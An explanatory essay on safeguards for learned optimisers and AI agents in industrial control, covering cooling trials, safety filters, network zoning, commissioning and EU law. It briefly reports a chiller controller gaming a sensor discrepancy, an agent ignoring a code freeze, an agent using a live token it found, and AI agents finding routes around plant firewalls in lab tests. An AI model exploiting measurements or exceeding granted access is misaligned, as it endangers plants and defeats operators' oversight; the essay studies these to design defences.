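In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that machine learning had reduced the energy used to cool Google's data centres. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe training neural networks on records from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy used by its computers. Two other groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the building outside its operating limits.

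This first system only gave advice, which staff vetted and carried out. They learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that following it took too much effort, so they asked whether the software could make the changes itself. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the software was doing so by 2018.

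Every five minutes, the newer system collected readings from a data centre and searched for the settings that would use the least energy. It dropped any low-confidence action and checked the rest against limits written by the operators. It then sent the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them. If the software broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and operators could switch back to the conventional rules at any time. Google also kept the software within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety.

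### From a proposed setpoint to a moving valve

In a similar arrangement on the five-metre solvent tank, a learned optimiser might send a new level setpoint every five minutes (an invented figure).

1. The optimiser proposes 4.5 metres. It has permission to write this one number and nothing else.
2. A few lines of ordinary code apply hard limits. They allow setpoints from 2 to 3.5 metres and changes of up to 0.1 metres at a time. The current setpoint is 3 metres, so the code clips the proposal to 3.1.
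3. The PLC at the tank checks the 3.1 against rules that plant engineers wrote separately. One rule refuses any increase while the downstream reactor is idle. If the PLC rejects the new setpoint, it keeps the old one.
4. A timer in the PLC, called a watchdog, checks that the optimiser is still running. Each message carries a counter that goes up by one. If the counter does not change for ten minutes, the PLC stops accepting setpoints.
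5. Conventional control takes over and returns the setpoint to 3 metres in small steps.

The counter is needed because a program that crashes can leave its last setpoint in the PLC's memory, where it looks like a fresh command.

The takeover is fairly easy here because the loop that moves the valve never stopped running. Takeover needs more care if the learned controller has been moving the valve directly. Suppose the valve is 62% open and the level is 0.2 metres below the setpoint. With a gain of 50 points per metre, the PID controller's proportional term is 10. If its accumulated term still holds 20 from the last time it ran, it will command 30% and the valve will suddenly close by 32 points. Engineers avoid this by setting the accumulated term to 52 at handover, so that the PID controller starts from 62%. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer among Google's safety mechanisms for the same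 reason.

These steps limit the harm a wrong objective can do but, like the plant's other protective layers, don't detect it. An optimiser whose objective wrongly rewarded a fuller tank could raise the setpoint to 3.5 metres in 25 minutes without any step blocking it. The plant therefore still needs its independent trips.

### Two buildings and 83 constraints

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account than Google's short one from 2018. It describes how DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, which supplies building-control systems, to run the chillers that cool water for air conditioning. The trials took place at two commercial facilities, one a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

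Every five minutes, the software generated up to about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It considered only combinations that met all 59 rules on the settings. This avoids a problem with clipping, where changing one setting can produce a combination that nobody has evaluated.

Another 24 limits applied to measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. The software had to predict these, and it used ten neural networks to do so. It kept a combination only if

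average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.2 °F on average. Adding a spread of 0.5 °F gives 44.7 °F, so the software keeps the combination, but adding a spread of 1.0 °F gives 45.2 °F, so it discards it. The predicted average must therefore be further below the limit when the networks disagree more. The 59 rules on settings were certain to hold, but the 24 limits on measurements held only if the predictions were right.

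The conventional controller ran each plant by default. The learned software gained control only when an operator turned a switch, and lost it automatically if it broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Trane then had to turn the switch again by hand to give the software back control.

The developers also used hand-written rules, rather than the neural networks, to decide how many chillers to run. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for chillers that could not turn on or off more than once every two hours.

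Writing the limits down took a long time. Building managers could say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted and left the software with no permitted action. Others prevented it from doing things the conventional controller did routinely, so the developers and Trane relaxed them. Relaxing a rule changes the objective of a live system, and a mistake in doing so could remove a limit that mattered.

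Early networks predicted energy use well while ignoring the settings entirely. The conventional controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so its records contained little evidence of how others would perform. Such a network is useless for comparing actions, but an ordinary accuracy score does not reveal the problem, so the developers built a separate set of tests from known relationships. For example, running two chillers instead of one wastes energy when the building needs little cooling but saves energy when it needs a lot. The developers also trained the networks only on data from periods when the learned software was in control, although the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much.

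Some sensors stuck, jumped or gave impossible values. Others gave conflicting readings, and in one case the software exploited the difference. The water supply had a limit of 45 °F, measured in a shared pipe. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor, so setting that chiller to 45 °F gave a pipe reading of 43 °F. The software learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a pipe reading of 45 °F.

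Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the sensor in the pipe is accurate. If that sensor reads 2 °F low, the water is really at 47 °F and over the limit. When two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which is right. In an air-conditioned building the worst result is probably some discomfort, but the same behaviour in a chemical reactor could be dangerous.

### Valves in chemical and gas plants

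Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, reported that reinforcement-learning software had run a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days in January and February 2022. The column, which separates liquids by boiling them, had been hard to automate, so operators set its valves by hand. It had to separate two substances with similar boiling points while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could suddenly disrupt it.

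The software learned in a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then compared its choices with past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also checked it against live data, as in shadow mode, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. When it took control, the plant's existing interlocks stayed in place and staff had a plan for a malfunction. The project took 18 months.

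Google's software chose settings for equipment that had its own controllers, whereas Yokogawa's adjusted the valves itself. No conventional controller could control the column, so if the software had failed, operators would presumably have had to run it manually again. They may become less able to do this as they lose practice. The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the software in 2023 after almost a year of use, and Yokogawa (2023) lists the end of manual inputs as a benefit because it reduces workload and human error.

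Yokogawa adds that the same learned model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence that the model is robust. But a model that works after one set of changes may not work after the next, so it still needs to be checked after each one.

The process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is more hazardous than cooling a building. Several learned controllers there run a unit that removes acid gases, which can include poisonous hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. According to Yokogawa (2025), engineers again began with a simulator, introduced the software in three phases and connected it to the plant's existing safety functions. The company was still carrying out a detailed evaluation when it announced the results in October 2025.

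### Savings and accident records

Every saving in the table comes from the companies that built or sold the software.

| Deployment | What the software controlled | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2016 (Evans and Gao) | Nothing directly; staff followed its advice | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google data centres, 2018 (Gamble and Gao) | Cooling settings | 12% better efficiency at launch, about 30% after nine months |
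| University campus and mixed-use complex (Luo and colleagues) | Chiller-plant settings | 9% and 13% of the plant's energy |
| Distillation column, Japan (Yokogawa) | Valves | 40% of the steam used to hold the liquid level |
| Fadhili gas plant, 2025 (Yokogawa) | Acid-gas removal | 10–15% of steam and amine solvent, about 5% of power |

The building trials provide the best evidence. The learned and conventional controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and the developers compared hours with similar weather and demand. Both controllers sometimes broke the comfort limits, at similar rates. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, so a midsummer trial might have found smaller savings. Google's 2018 figures compare the data centres before and after the software took over, so other changes there could account for part of the improvement.

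*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the building trials as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the software might have been a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom work at DeepMind, write that their algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. Which kind of software it was makes little difference to the safeguards, since both kinds can learn a wrong prediction from their data.

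The absence of reported accidents is weaker evidence than the savings, because successful deployments are more likely to become public than failed ones. The tests were also too short to rule out rare accidents. If accidents happened at random, a controller that caused one every 35 days on average would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing a 35-day test without one. A controller that averaged one accident a year would have the same chance of running for a year without one.

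### A filter that slows the approach to a limit

A safety filter checks each command against the current state of the plant and changes it only if necessary. Unlike a fixed limit on a setpoint, it can account for how quickly the process is approaching danger. One common type uses a control barrier function, whose value is positive while the process is safe and reaches zero at the safety limit.

For a tank with a limit of 5 metres, the function can simply be the remaining margin,

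h = 5 − L,

where L is the level in metres. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −0.5h, which means dL/dt ≤ 0.5 × (5 − L),

with time in hours. The level may therefore rise each hour by no more than half the remaining margin. At 4 metres the filter allows 0.5 metres an hour, and at 4.8 metres it allows only 0.1. If the optimiser asks for 0.4 metres an hour at 4.8 metres, the filter reduces the flow until the level rises at 0.1. It leaves slower requests alone. Even if the optimiser always asks for the maximum, the margin halves about every 1.4 hours and never quite reaches zero.

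Now suppose the level sensor reads 0.3 metres low. When the true level is 4.8 metres, the filter receives a reading of 4.5 and allows a rise of 0.25 metres an hour, two and a half times the correct rate. It would let the true level approach 5.3 metres. If the optimiser raises the level as fast as the filter allows, the water passes the 5-metre limit after about an hour, while the filter, calculating correctly from the wrong measurement, still finds a margin of 0.3 metres.

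Engineers can allow for a known error by lowering the limit. With a limit of 4.7 metres, the faulty reading of 4.5 metres gives an allowed rise of 0.1 metres an hour, and the true level never passes 5 metres. This loses 0.3 metres of storage whenever the sensor is accurate, and it does not help if the error grows, as it did at Taum Sauk, where the sensors were more than a metre out by the time the reservoir failed.

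The filter also has to control everything that raises the level. If a second pipe adds 0.2 metres an hour and the filter cannot close it, shutting the first inlet won't keep the tank within its limit.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on robots, uses a more general test. It assumes that engineers already have a fallback controller that can keep the machine safe if it starts in any of a certain set of states. A learned policy passes only if every action it might take leads to a state in that set. On the tank, the optimiser could open the inlet only while the fallback controller still had time to close it. The proof uses a simplified model of the system, so its guarantee applies to the real one only as far as the model includes everything that could go wrong.

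### Handing uncertain cases to conventional control

A learned controller can also pass difficult decisions to a conventional one. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tests this on the management of a local electricity network. When the learned controller's uncertainty about a situation exceeds a threshold, a conventional solver makes the decision instead. At one threshold, this removed 88% of the gap in constraint cost, the study's measure of broken network limits, but the solver was making 61.5% of the decisions.

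*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea before a learned controller starts running. Its test approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, the plant stays under PID or model predictive control. In trials on papermaking and a standard chemical-process benchmark, the test had a wrong-approval rate of 4.4%. The test checks a controller against a written list of requirements, so it can correctly approve a controller even when the requirements are wrong. *DEPLOY-RL* warns that using the method outside the conditions it was verified for could make a plant less safe.

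Uncertainty is also a poor detector of false readings. Neural networks' outputs tend to differ under conditions that were rare in their training data, but a sensor stuck at an ordinary value produces familiar input. If the tank's sensor is stuck at 4.5 metres, its readings may resemble those from a hundred earlier afternoons, and the networks will all output the same action.

### Language models at the controls

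Language models bring further problems, including slow answers and mistakes in physics. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested several models on two tasks in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*. ABB, which sells industrial control systems, helps fund their laboratory at Imperial College London.

In the first task, a planning exercise, the model received a map of plant states and the permitted moves between them, and had to find a route from a fault back to normal operation. A checker returned invalid routes for another attempt, up to five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 80 to 100% of the maps at the first attempt, depending on map size, and all of them within the five retries. A small Llama model found a valid route on only 30% of the largest maps, often repeating routes it had been told to avoid. An ordinary search program can solve such maps exactly, so the results are better evidence of whether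 the models follow rules than of whether a plant needs them for this job.

In the second task, the models controlled two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan, and had to hold the average temperature at a target. After a model proposed the power for each heater, other software agents checked whether the temperature would move the right way and whether the power was within its limits. If either check failed, they requested a new proposal. The researchers also built a simulated copy of the heaters because results on the real ones were hard to reproduce.

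| Controller in Vyas and Mercangöz | Average error on real heaters, degrees | Average error in simulation, degrees |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 2.12 |

GPT-3.5's error was about a third higher than PID's on the real heaters and nearly three times as high in the simulation, so Vyas and Mercangöz are generous in describing the performance as similar.

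On the real equipment, each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running at their old power during the delay, so the model was working from outdated temperatures. This disrupted the checking process and led to more retries. In a tank whose level rises ten centimetres a minute, a 34-second delay adds about six centimetres. That may be tolerable, but the delay would be too long for the fastest control loops.

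Some of the physics was also wrong. One model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and the hotter one overheated. Another ignored the heat lost to the room. In one comparison, the temperature should have risen by about half a degree between 3 and 30 seconds, but the model predicted a rise of nearly four degrees. These models are several generations old by 2026, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. The experiment still shows why a plausible explanation from a model can't replace a separate calculation.

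*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) pairs a language model that defends a water-treatment plant against cyberattacks with a program that forecasts tank levels. When the program predicts that a tank will get too full, the language model suggests three ways to drain it. Ordinary code rejects suggestions that would add water or exceed the equipment's limits. The forecasting program then lowers its forecast by the amount each remaining suggestion would drain and picks the suggestion with the lowest peak.

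In 15 simulated attacks on recorded plant data, the system carried out no physically invalid action, but it kept the tank below the threshold in only five, compared with four and two for two older forecasting methods. No real valves were operated, and the calculation assumes that each drain works exactly as requested. Some of the attacks also imitated a drifting or noisy sensor instead of rising water. Draining a real tank in response to a false reading could empty it, and the forecast would not reveal the mistake because it starts from the same reading. If none of the suggestions improves the forecast, the system only keeps monitoring, which is a poor fallback when the tank is actually filling.

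Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that language models start as non-critical advisers, flagging unusual conditions or recommending a response to a fault, before being given direct control. They note that their rig was small and slow and had a single target, so it cannot show how a model would cope with a full plant. Advice is safer only while operators have the time and information to reject it. Google's operators found that carrying out the software's advice was too much work, and staff at other plants who feel the same may start approving recommendations without checking them.

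## Keeping an optimiser off the wrong network

Engineers write an optimiser's limits for one piece of equipment. A setpoint of 3.1 metres is harmless in the five-metre solvent tank but would overflow a neighbouring 2.5-metre tank. Plants therefore also need ways to keep an optimiser from reaching the wrong equipment, and to find a wrong connection before the optimiser takes control. Network security gets most of the official attention but catches only some of these errors.

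### Zones and the links between them

IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial cybersecurity, divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are controlled links between zones. In its edition of one part of the series, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) lists the steps engineers follow. They define the system, divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk for each, set a target level of security and document the result.

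For the solvent tank, the list of permitted links might look like this (an invented example):

| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tank PLC | SCADA | Level, valve position, alarms |
| SCADA | Tank PLC | Operators' commands |
| Live optimiser | Tank PLC | One level setpoint |
| Simulator and test optimiser | Tank PLC | Nothing |
| Business network | Tank PLC | Nothing |

Firewalls between the zones block any traffic that is not on the permitted list. If an engineer testing a scheduling program enters the working plant's address by mistake, the firewall discards the program's commands.

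In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners recommend a written business case for every new connection. The business case should explain why the plant needs the connection, what could go wrong, which outside services the plant would come to depend on, and which senior person is accountable. The guidance is mainly about attackers, but the same questions can expose mistakes. At Hatch, a business case would have required someone to explain why an office computer needed to write to a control system.

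Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, told Food Engineering that companies following IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI", because a firewall blocks any AI that tries to communicate outside its zone without permission. The firewall can stop a feature that sends plant data to its supplier, but not one that writes a bad setpoint to a PLC in its own zone, because that command never crosses a firewall.

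Narrower permissions can reduce this risk. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government bodies, applies the principle that a program should not get access merely because it is inside the network. It describes separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. NCSC also recommends checking messages at each boundary against a description of the expected structure and values. On the solvent tank, the check could accept only a single number between 2 and 3.5.

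Separation can also fail without anyone noticing. CISA warns that "segmentation alone is not foolproof", since people can bridge an isolated network, misconfigure it or write rules that allow too much. According to NCSC, an unsecured radio link may not appear on the network diagram. Anthropic believed its test machines were offline when they were not. A plant therefore has to test its separation, for instance by trying to reach the PLC from the test zone before each trial and confirming that the attempt fails.

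Infocom reports that firewalls, segmentation and endpoint protection delayed or blocked some of the AI agents' actions in Booz Allen's preliminary laboratory tests of October 2026. However, the agents often found another route, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

### One-way export and read-only access

An optimiser usually needs plant data long before it needs control. The nine-agency guidance on AI that CISA published in December 2025 advises plants to push this data out instead of giving an AI system lasting access to their network. NCSC describes how to do this with a historian, the archive where a plant stores its readings. The plant sends a copy of the data to a second historian in a buffer network, and outside users query that copy.

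When a plant computer opens an ordinary network connection to send data out, the computer at the other end can usually send data back over it. A data diode prevents this physically, for example with a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. NCSC points out that a misconfiguration cannot restore two-way communication through a diode. With a diode at Hatch, the control system would have kept its data even if the office computer restarted with an empty table.

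A data diode suits an optimiser that only gives advice. One that controls the tank needs a route back into the plant, so it should have read-only access until it passes its tests, and then permission to write a single setpoint. The PLC, or a gateway in front of it, has to enforce this permission. Replit's code freeze, for example, failed because it was only an instruction to the agent.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that manage computer networks. The paper defines each level of autonomy by the tools an agent can read with, the tools it can write with, and the checks it cannot bypass. It also separates proposing a change from carrying it out, so an agent can be allowed to do only the first.

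Their survey finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or run without supervision. The survey covers computer networks and cloud services, where engineers can often undo a bad change. Engineers often can't undo one in an industrial plant, so the incomplete evidence is a reason for more caution there.

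### Credentials and device identity

Separate credentials for test and live systems catch a mistake that firewalls may miss, which is a program running in the right place with the wrong permissions. The procedure has four parts:

1. Create different accounts and keys for the test and live systems.
2. Set each system to reject the other's keys.
3. Store the live keys where test programs cannot read them.
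4. Limit each live key to one task and give it an expiry date.

At PocketOS, steps 3 and 4 would each have reduced the danger from the live token that the agent found.

CISA's zero-trust guide similarly separates office accounts from plant accounts, and advises against connecting the two identity systems directly. The December guidance adds that logs should identify an AI system separately from people and other machines. If every program and operator shared one login, as the operators did at Olympic, investigators could not tell who or what had changed a setpoint.

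An optimiser also has to check which device it has reached. Before sending its first command, it could read the PLC's serial number and control program version and compare them with an approved list. Pump and valve names won't work for this check, because a good simulator copies them. The PLC should also check the optimiser's identity and reject commands from the test version. That protection does not depend on the optimiser drawing the right conclusion, which Anthropic's models often failed to do.

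Digital signatures make both checks harder to fool. But according to CISA, most industrial networks have no authentication, so a device may accept a command from any computer that can reach it. CISA considers signatures generally safer than full encryption in a plant. If messages are signed but not encrypted, an expired certificate will not stop operations.

An identity check can confirm that an optimiser has reached the right PLC, but not that the PLC's sensor is in the right pipe. The Winthrop Avenue regulators would have passed any check of their serial numbers, even though they were sensing pressure in the wrong pipe.

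### Commissioning one loop at a time

Engineers look for physical errors of this kind when they commission a plant. On the solvent tank, with its 4-to-20 milliamp level sensor, two people could test the loop as follows:

1. Feed 12 milliamps into the wiring at the sensor. The control-room screen should show 2.5 metres for this tank, and no other reading should change.
2. Measure the real level with a dipstick and compare it with the sensor's reading.
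3. Command the inlet valve to open to 25% while one person stands beside it. The right valve should move, and it should open.
4. With the controller running, raise the real level a few centimetres by another route. The reading should rise and the controller should start to close the inlet valve.
5. Test each trip from its sensor to the valve it closes.

Feeding in a test current catches crossed wires and wrong scales, but it misses a temperature sensor left lying in a cool room. Changing the process itself catches both the misplaced sensor and a reversed sign. A reversed loop with a low gain may look only sluggish on a chart, but a person beside the valve can see the valve move the wrong way.

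Engineers can then repeat the test through the optimiser by having it request one small setpoint change and checking that only the intended loop responds. This is the most direct test for a connection to the wrong equipment because it doesn't rely on names, addresses or drawings.

The test has to reproduce the conditions in which the equipment will run. At Winthrop Avenue, the old and new mains were joined from 2016 until the afternoon of the accident. Their pressures were equal, so a test while they were joined would have shown the regulators responding correctly. To find the fault, the crew would have had to close the bypass valves briefly while a technician at the station watched the regulators and stood ready to isolate them.

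A test result can also go out of date. Taum Sauk's level sensors agreed closely with the power-house gauge in early 2005, but by December they were off by four feet. Engineers should repeat the comparison regularly and after anything that could have moved a sensor.

### Shadow mode

The December guidance recommends trying an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from production. These can include hardware in the loop, which means real controllers connected to a simulated process. Operators should move the AI system to the live plant only after enough of this testing, and should then test it further there.

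In shadow mode, an optimiser receives live data while the plant records its proposed commands without carrying them out. Engineers compare each proposal with what the operators did. Repeated proposals to open the inlet when the tank is already too full would reveal a reversed sign, and proposals that stay near the upper limit might reveal a wrong goal.

Shadow mode cannot reveal a wrong output address or show how the plant would respond to the optimiser's proposals, because the optimiser sends nothing to the equipment. An overly aggressive optimiser may look sensible in the log because operators are keeping the level steady. If the optimiser shares a faulty sensor with the conventional controller, both will respond to the same false reading.

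Short trials can also miss rare events. If a dangerous combination of conditions occurs at random about once a year, a 30-day trial has only about an 8% chance of including it. Engineers can partly compensate by replaying records of past upsets, as Yokogawa did for its distillation column.

### Staged release and rollback

After shadow mode, a plant can give the optimiser control of a small part of the process. A site with ten similar tanks might start with one, allow setpoint changes of no more than five centimetres, and write down in advance what would end the trial. It could extend control to the other tanks after a month without trouble. Software companies call a limited first stage like the one-tank trial a canary release.

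A staged rollout has to include the part that might be wrong. Knight Capital installed its new code a few servers at a time, but orders for the new programme reached all eight on the same morning. Testing the programme on one random server would have missed the fault seven times out of eight. Sending a small test order through each server, with an automatic cap on the resulting trades, would have exposed it.

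Rollback restores the previous version if a stage goes badly. Engineers need to rehearse it and include settings and data as well as the program. Knight restored its old software without changing the flag on incoming orders, which spread the fault to the other seven servers.

The December guidance advises plants to provide a way to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poor the AI's results can get before that fallback takes over. Under the guidance, emergency procedures should also cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it.

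A plant then has to decide whether the optimiser may act without a person's approval. CISA and its partners advise limiting this, for safety and because the software may respond too slowly. They also warn that problems can grow before operators notice them. They are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can invent plausible but false information.

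Approving every command may not be practical, since an optimiser that proposes new settings every five minutes produces 288 proposals a day. Where AI actively updates control logic, the guidance suggests requiring human intervention only when a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the plant's state triggers it. On the solvent tank, an operator might have to approve any change to the optimiser's limits, while the software adjusts routine setpoints within those limits without approval.

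### Management of change

Tests before release cannot catch a mistake that someone makes a year later. Management of change is meant to catch those. CISA's zero-trust guide describes a board that reviews a proposed change from several perspectives:

- Engineers check whether it will work.
- Safety staff consider whether it could weaken a safety system or add a hazard.
- Operators look for disruption to the process.
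- Maintenance staff assess the long-term work and cost.
- Someone confirms that the equipment has enough space, power and physical capacity.

A manager then authorises the change, and staff record the decision and the technical details. They also make a full backup of the system immediately before and after the work.

The reviewers can consider an optimiser only if they know it exists. The December guidance therefore calls for an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. For each optimiser, the inventory could also list every sensor it reads and every device it commands. Anyone proposing to move a sensor could then see which optimisers the move would affect.

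Some changes don't look like engineering work, such as a supplier updating an AI feature inside a controller or an employee widening a program's permissions to finish a test. The guidance advises plants to use their contracts to obtain details of embedded AI, and to keep control over whether those features are on. It also warns that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate, so the software may need new tests even if it hasn't changed.

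A review can also fail, as it did at Columbia Gas, where the department that maintained the regulator stations did not have to sign off on the work. The people who maintain the affected sensors and valves need the power to block a change until they have checked it.

### Barriers in the earlier cases

The table shows how these practices apply to the earlier cases. The analysis is the author's own, and investigators did not necessarily reach the same judgements about what would have helped.

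| Case | Barrier that was absent | Barrier that was present but failed | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | Management of change for pipe replacement | Backup regulator; safety reviews | Mandatory review by the department that maintained the stations; a supervised trial isolation of the old main |
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | Routine comparison with the power-house gauge | Backup probes | A check of probe heights against the wall survey; a supervised slow filling |
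| Knight Capital, 2012 | Second-person check; automatic limit on the router | Installation in stages; warning emails | A capped test order through every server |
| Hatch, 2008 | One-way data export | Separation of office and plant networks | A data diode; a test of the update away from the live system |
| Olympic pipeline, 1999 | Tests of database changes on a separate computer | Backup computer | Off-line testing before the change |
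| NORAD, 1979 | A separate test centre | Whatever kept test data off the live display | Physically separate test computers |
| Replit, 2025 | Automatic separation of test and live databases | Code freeze | A test account with no access to live data |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A token limited to its purpose | Separate test environment | Live credentials stored out of the agent's reach |
| Claude tests, 2026 | A check for internet access before each run | Supposed isolation from the internet | No internet by default, verified before every run |

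In most of these cases the organisation already had a barrier, and people relied on it without checking that it covered the fault that occurred. Another of the same kind might not have helped. For example, a second backup computer at Olympic would have copied the bad records too.

The table relies on hindsight. It also includes only failures, so it can't show how often each practice prevents an accident or which one deserves the most money. Some of the suggested remedies could also have failed, particularly those that depend on a person noticing something.

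### When the wrong connection is a pipe

Network separation would not have prevented the Merrimack Valley explosions, because the regulators took their pressure readings through a pipe from the abandoned main. Even if Columbia Gas had put a data diode on every network connection it owned, the main would still have lost pressure and the regulators would still have opened.

The company's SCADA system was effectively read-only in that area. The controller in Ohio had no remotely operated valve, and adding one would have required an inbound command path, which operators are advised to minimise for security. A plant has to weigh the risk of a wrong command against the risk of being unable to send the right one. One compromise is to allow a remote command that can only close the valve, if closing it is safe.

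Engineers can draw a physical equivalent of a network diagram by tracing each measurement back to the process. For every controller, they can mark where it measures and what it moves, then check whether a closed valve, a cut pipe or a loose bracket could separate the two. This would have led them to the bypass at Salem Street, half a mile from Winthrop Avenue, and to the pipe that held the level sensors at Taum Sauk.

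### Costs and objections

Old equipment is the most common obstacle. Industrial devices can stay in service for decades, and many cannot keep useful logs or check who is sending a command. CISA warns that even an ordinary network scan to make an inventory can knock an old device offline, and recommends listening passively to network traffic instead. CISA also accepts that a separate system for testing software updates may cost too much. If so, a plant can at least ask its suppliers how they tested the software.

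The NCSC advises plants to treat obsolete devices as untrusted and put newer equipment between them and outside networks. It regards this as a temporary measure while the plant sets a date for replacement, but a plant that can't afford the replacement may rely on it for a long time.

Commissioning tests also take staff time. If two people need half an hour for each loop, a plant with 400 loops needs 400 person-hours, or ten weeks for one full-time employee. Engineers can reduce the time by testing only the loops that a new optimiser reads or commands, but they first need an accurate list of them.

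Suppliers often need remote access to diagnose faults, and banning it could delay an urgent repair. Both agencies recommend routing each session through an intermediate computer that controls and monitors it, and opening access only when the plant needs it. Some devices with built-in AI may not work without an internet connection, so the December guidance suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run on site. Strict controls can also lock out the plant's own operators in an emergency. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that work for a limited time and leave a detailed record.

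Small utilities may have nobody to do any of this. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* argues that the smallest industrial sites generally lack the expertise to understand such abstract advice. Waterfall sells one-way gateways and would benefit if those sites bought equipment instead. But NCSC itself recognises that organisations with limited resources may not manage every step at once, and it describes its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. The December guidance is also voluntary.

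A small waterworks can still take the cheapest precaution and not connect an optimiser to its pumps. In its summary of the December guidance, the US National Security Agency advises using AI in a plant only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). If a timer and a level switch already run the pumps adequately, the possible saving may be too small to pay for the staff needed to supervise anything more complicated. A utility that wants the savings anyway can send a copy of its readings to an outside optimiser and have an operator enter any change by hand.

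## Laws, standards and responsibility

Most of the precautions described so far are voluntary. Of the binding rules, the older ones on plant safety and grid security come closest to covering a misconfigured optimiser. They apply to important equipment whatever software runs it. The newer AI laws and bills either do not apply yet or mainly cover other software. Under most of these rules, the plant's owner is responsible first, even if an outside firm made the mistake.

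### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk categories listed in the Act's Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A waterworks' pump optimiser falls into this category only if it counts as both an AI system and a safety component.

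The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both definitions. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition covers a learned controller or a language-model agent, but not a PID loop that follows a fixed rule. Commission guidelines from 2025 also exclude some software that speeds up established optimisation methods, so certain model predictive controllers and market solvers may be exempt. None of the physical accidents described earlier involved an AI system in this sense.

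A safety component is either meant to prevent or reduce risks to people and property, or its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Commission treats these as alternatives, so a system with no safety purpose can qualify if its failure would put people or property at risk. For example, an optimiser may be used only to cut a waterworks' electricity bill, but if it lets the pressure fall too far, dirty groundwater can seep into the mains through leaks and endanger health.

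The owner's lawyers could point out that Annex III covers only systems *intended* as safety components. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, whereas a pump controller is needed. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet every one of its conditions. The lawyers could also argue that an optimiser with a wrong objective has not failed or malfunctioned, since it is doing what someone programmed it to do. The definition's wording allows that reading, though it would defeat much of the definition's purpose.

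The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, features that only optimise performance are not automatically high-risk if their failure poses no danger to health or safety. This does not apply to an optimiser that can contaminate the water, but it may encourage suppliers to describe their products as energy-saving tools. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, are meant to settle such cases with examples, which the Commission says are not exhaustive.

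If the optimiser is high-risk, its supplier must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. It must also withstand errors and faults, including those caused by interacting with people or other systems, and if it keeps learning, it must not learn from its own biased outputs. These duties are directly relevant to stuck sensors and runaway loops. The plant must assign oversight to competent people, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, but even they may have too little time to stop the optimiser.

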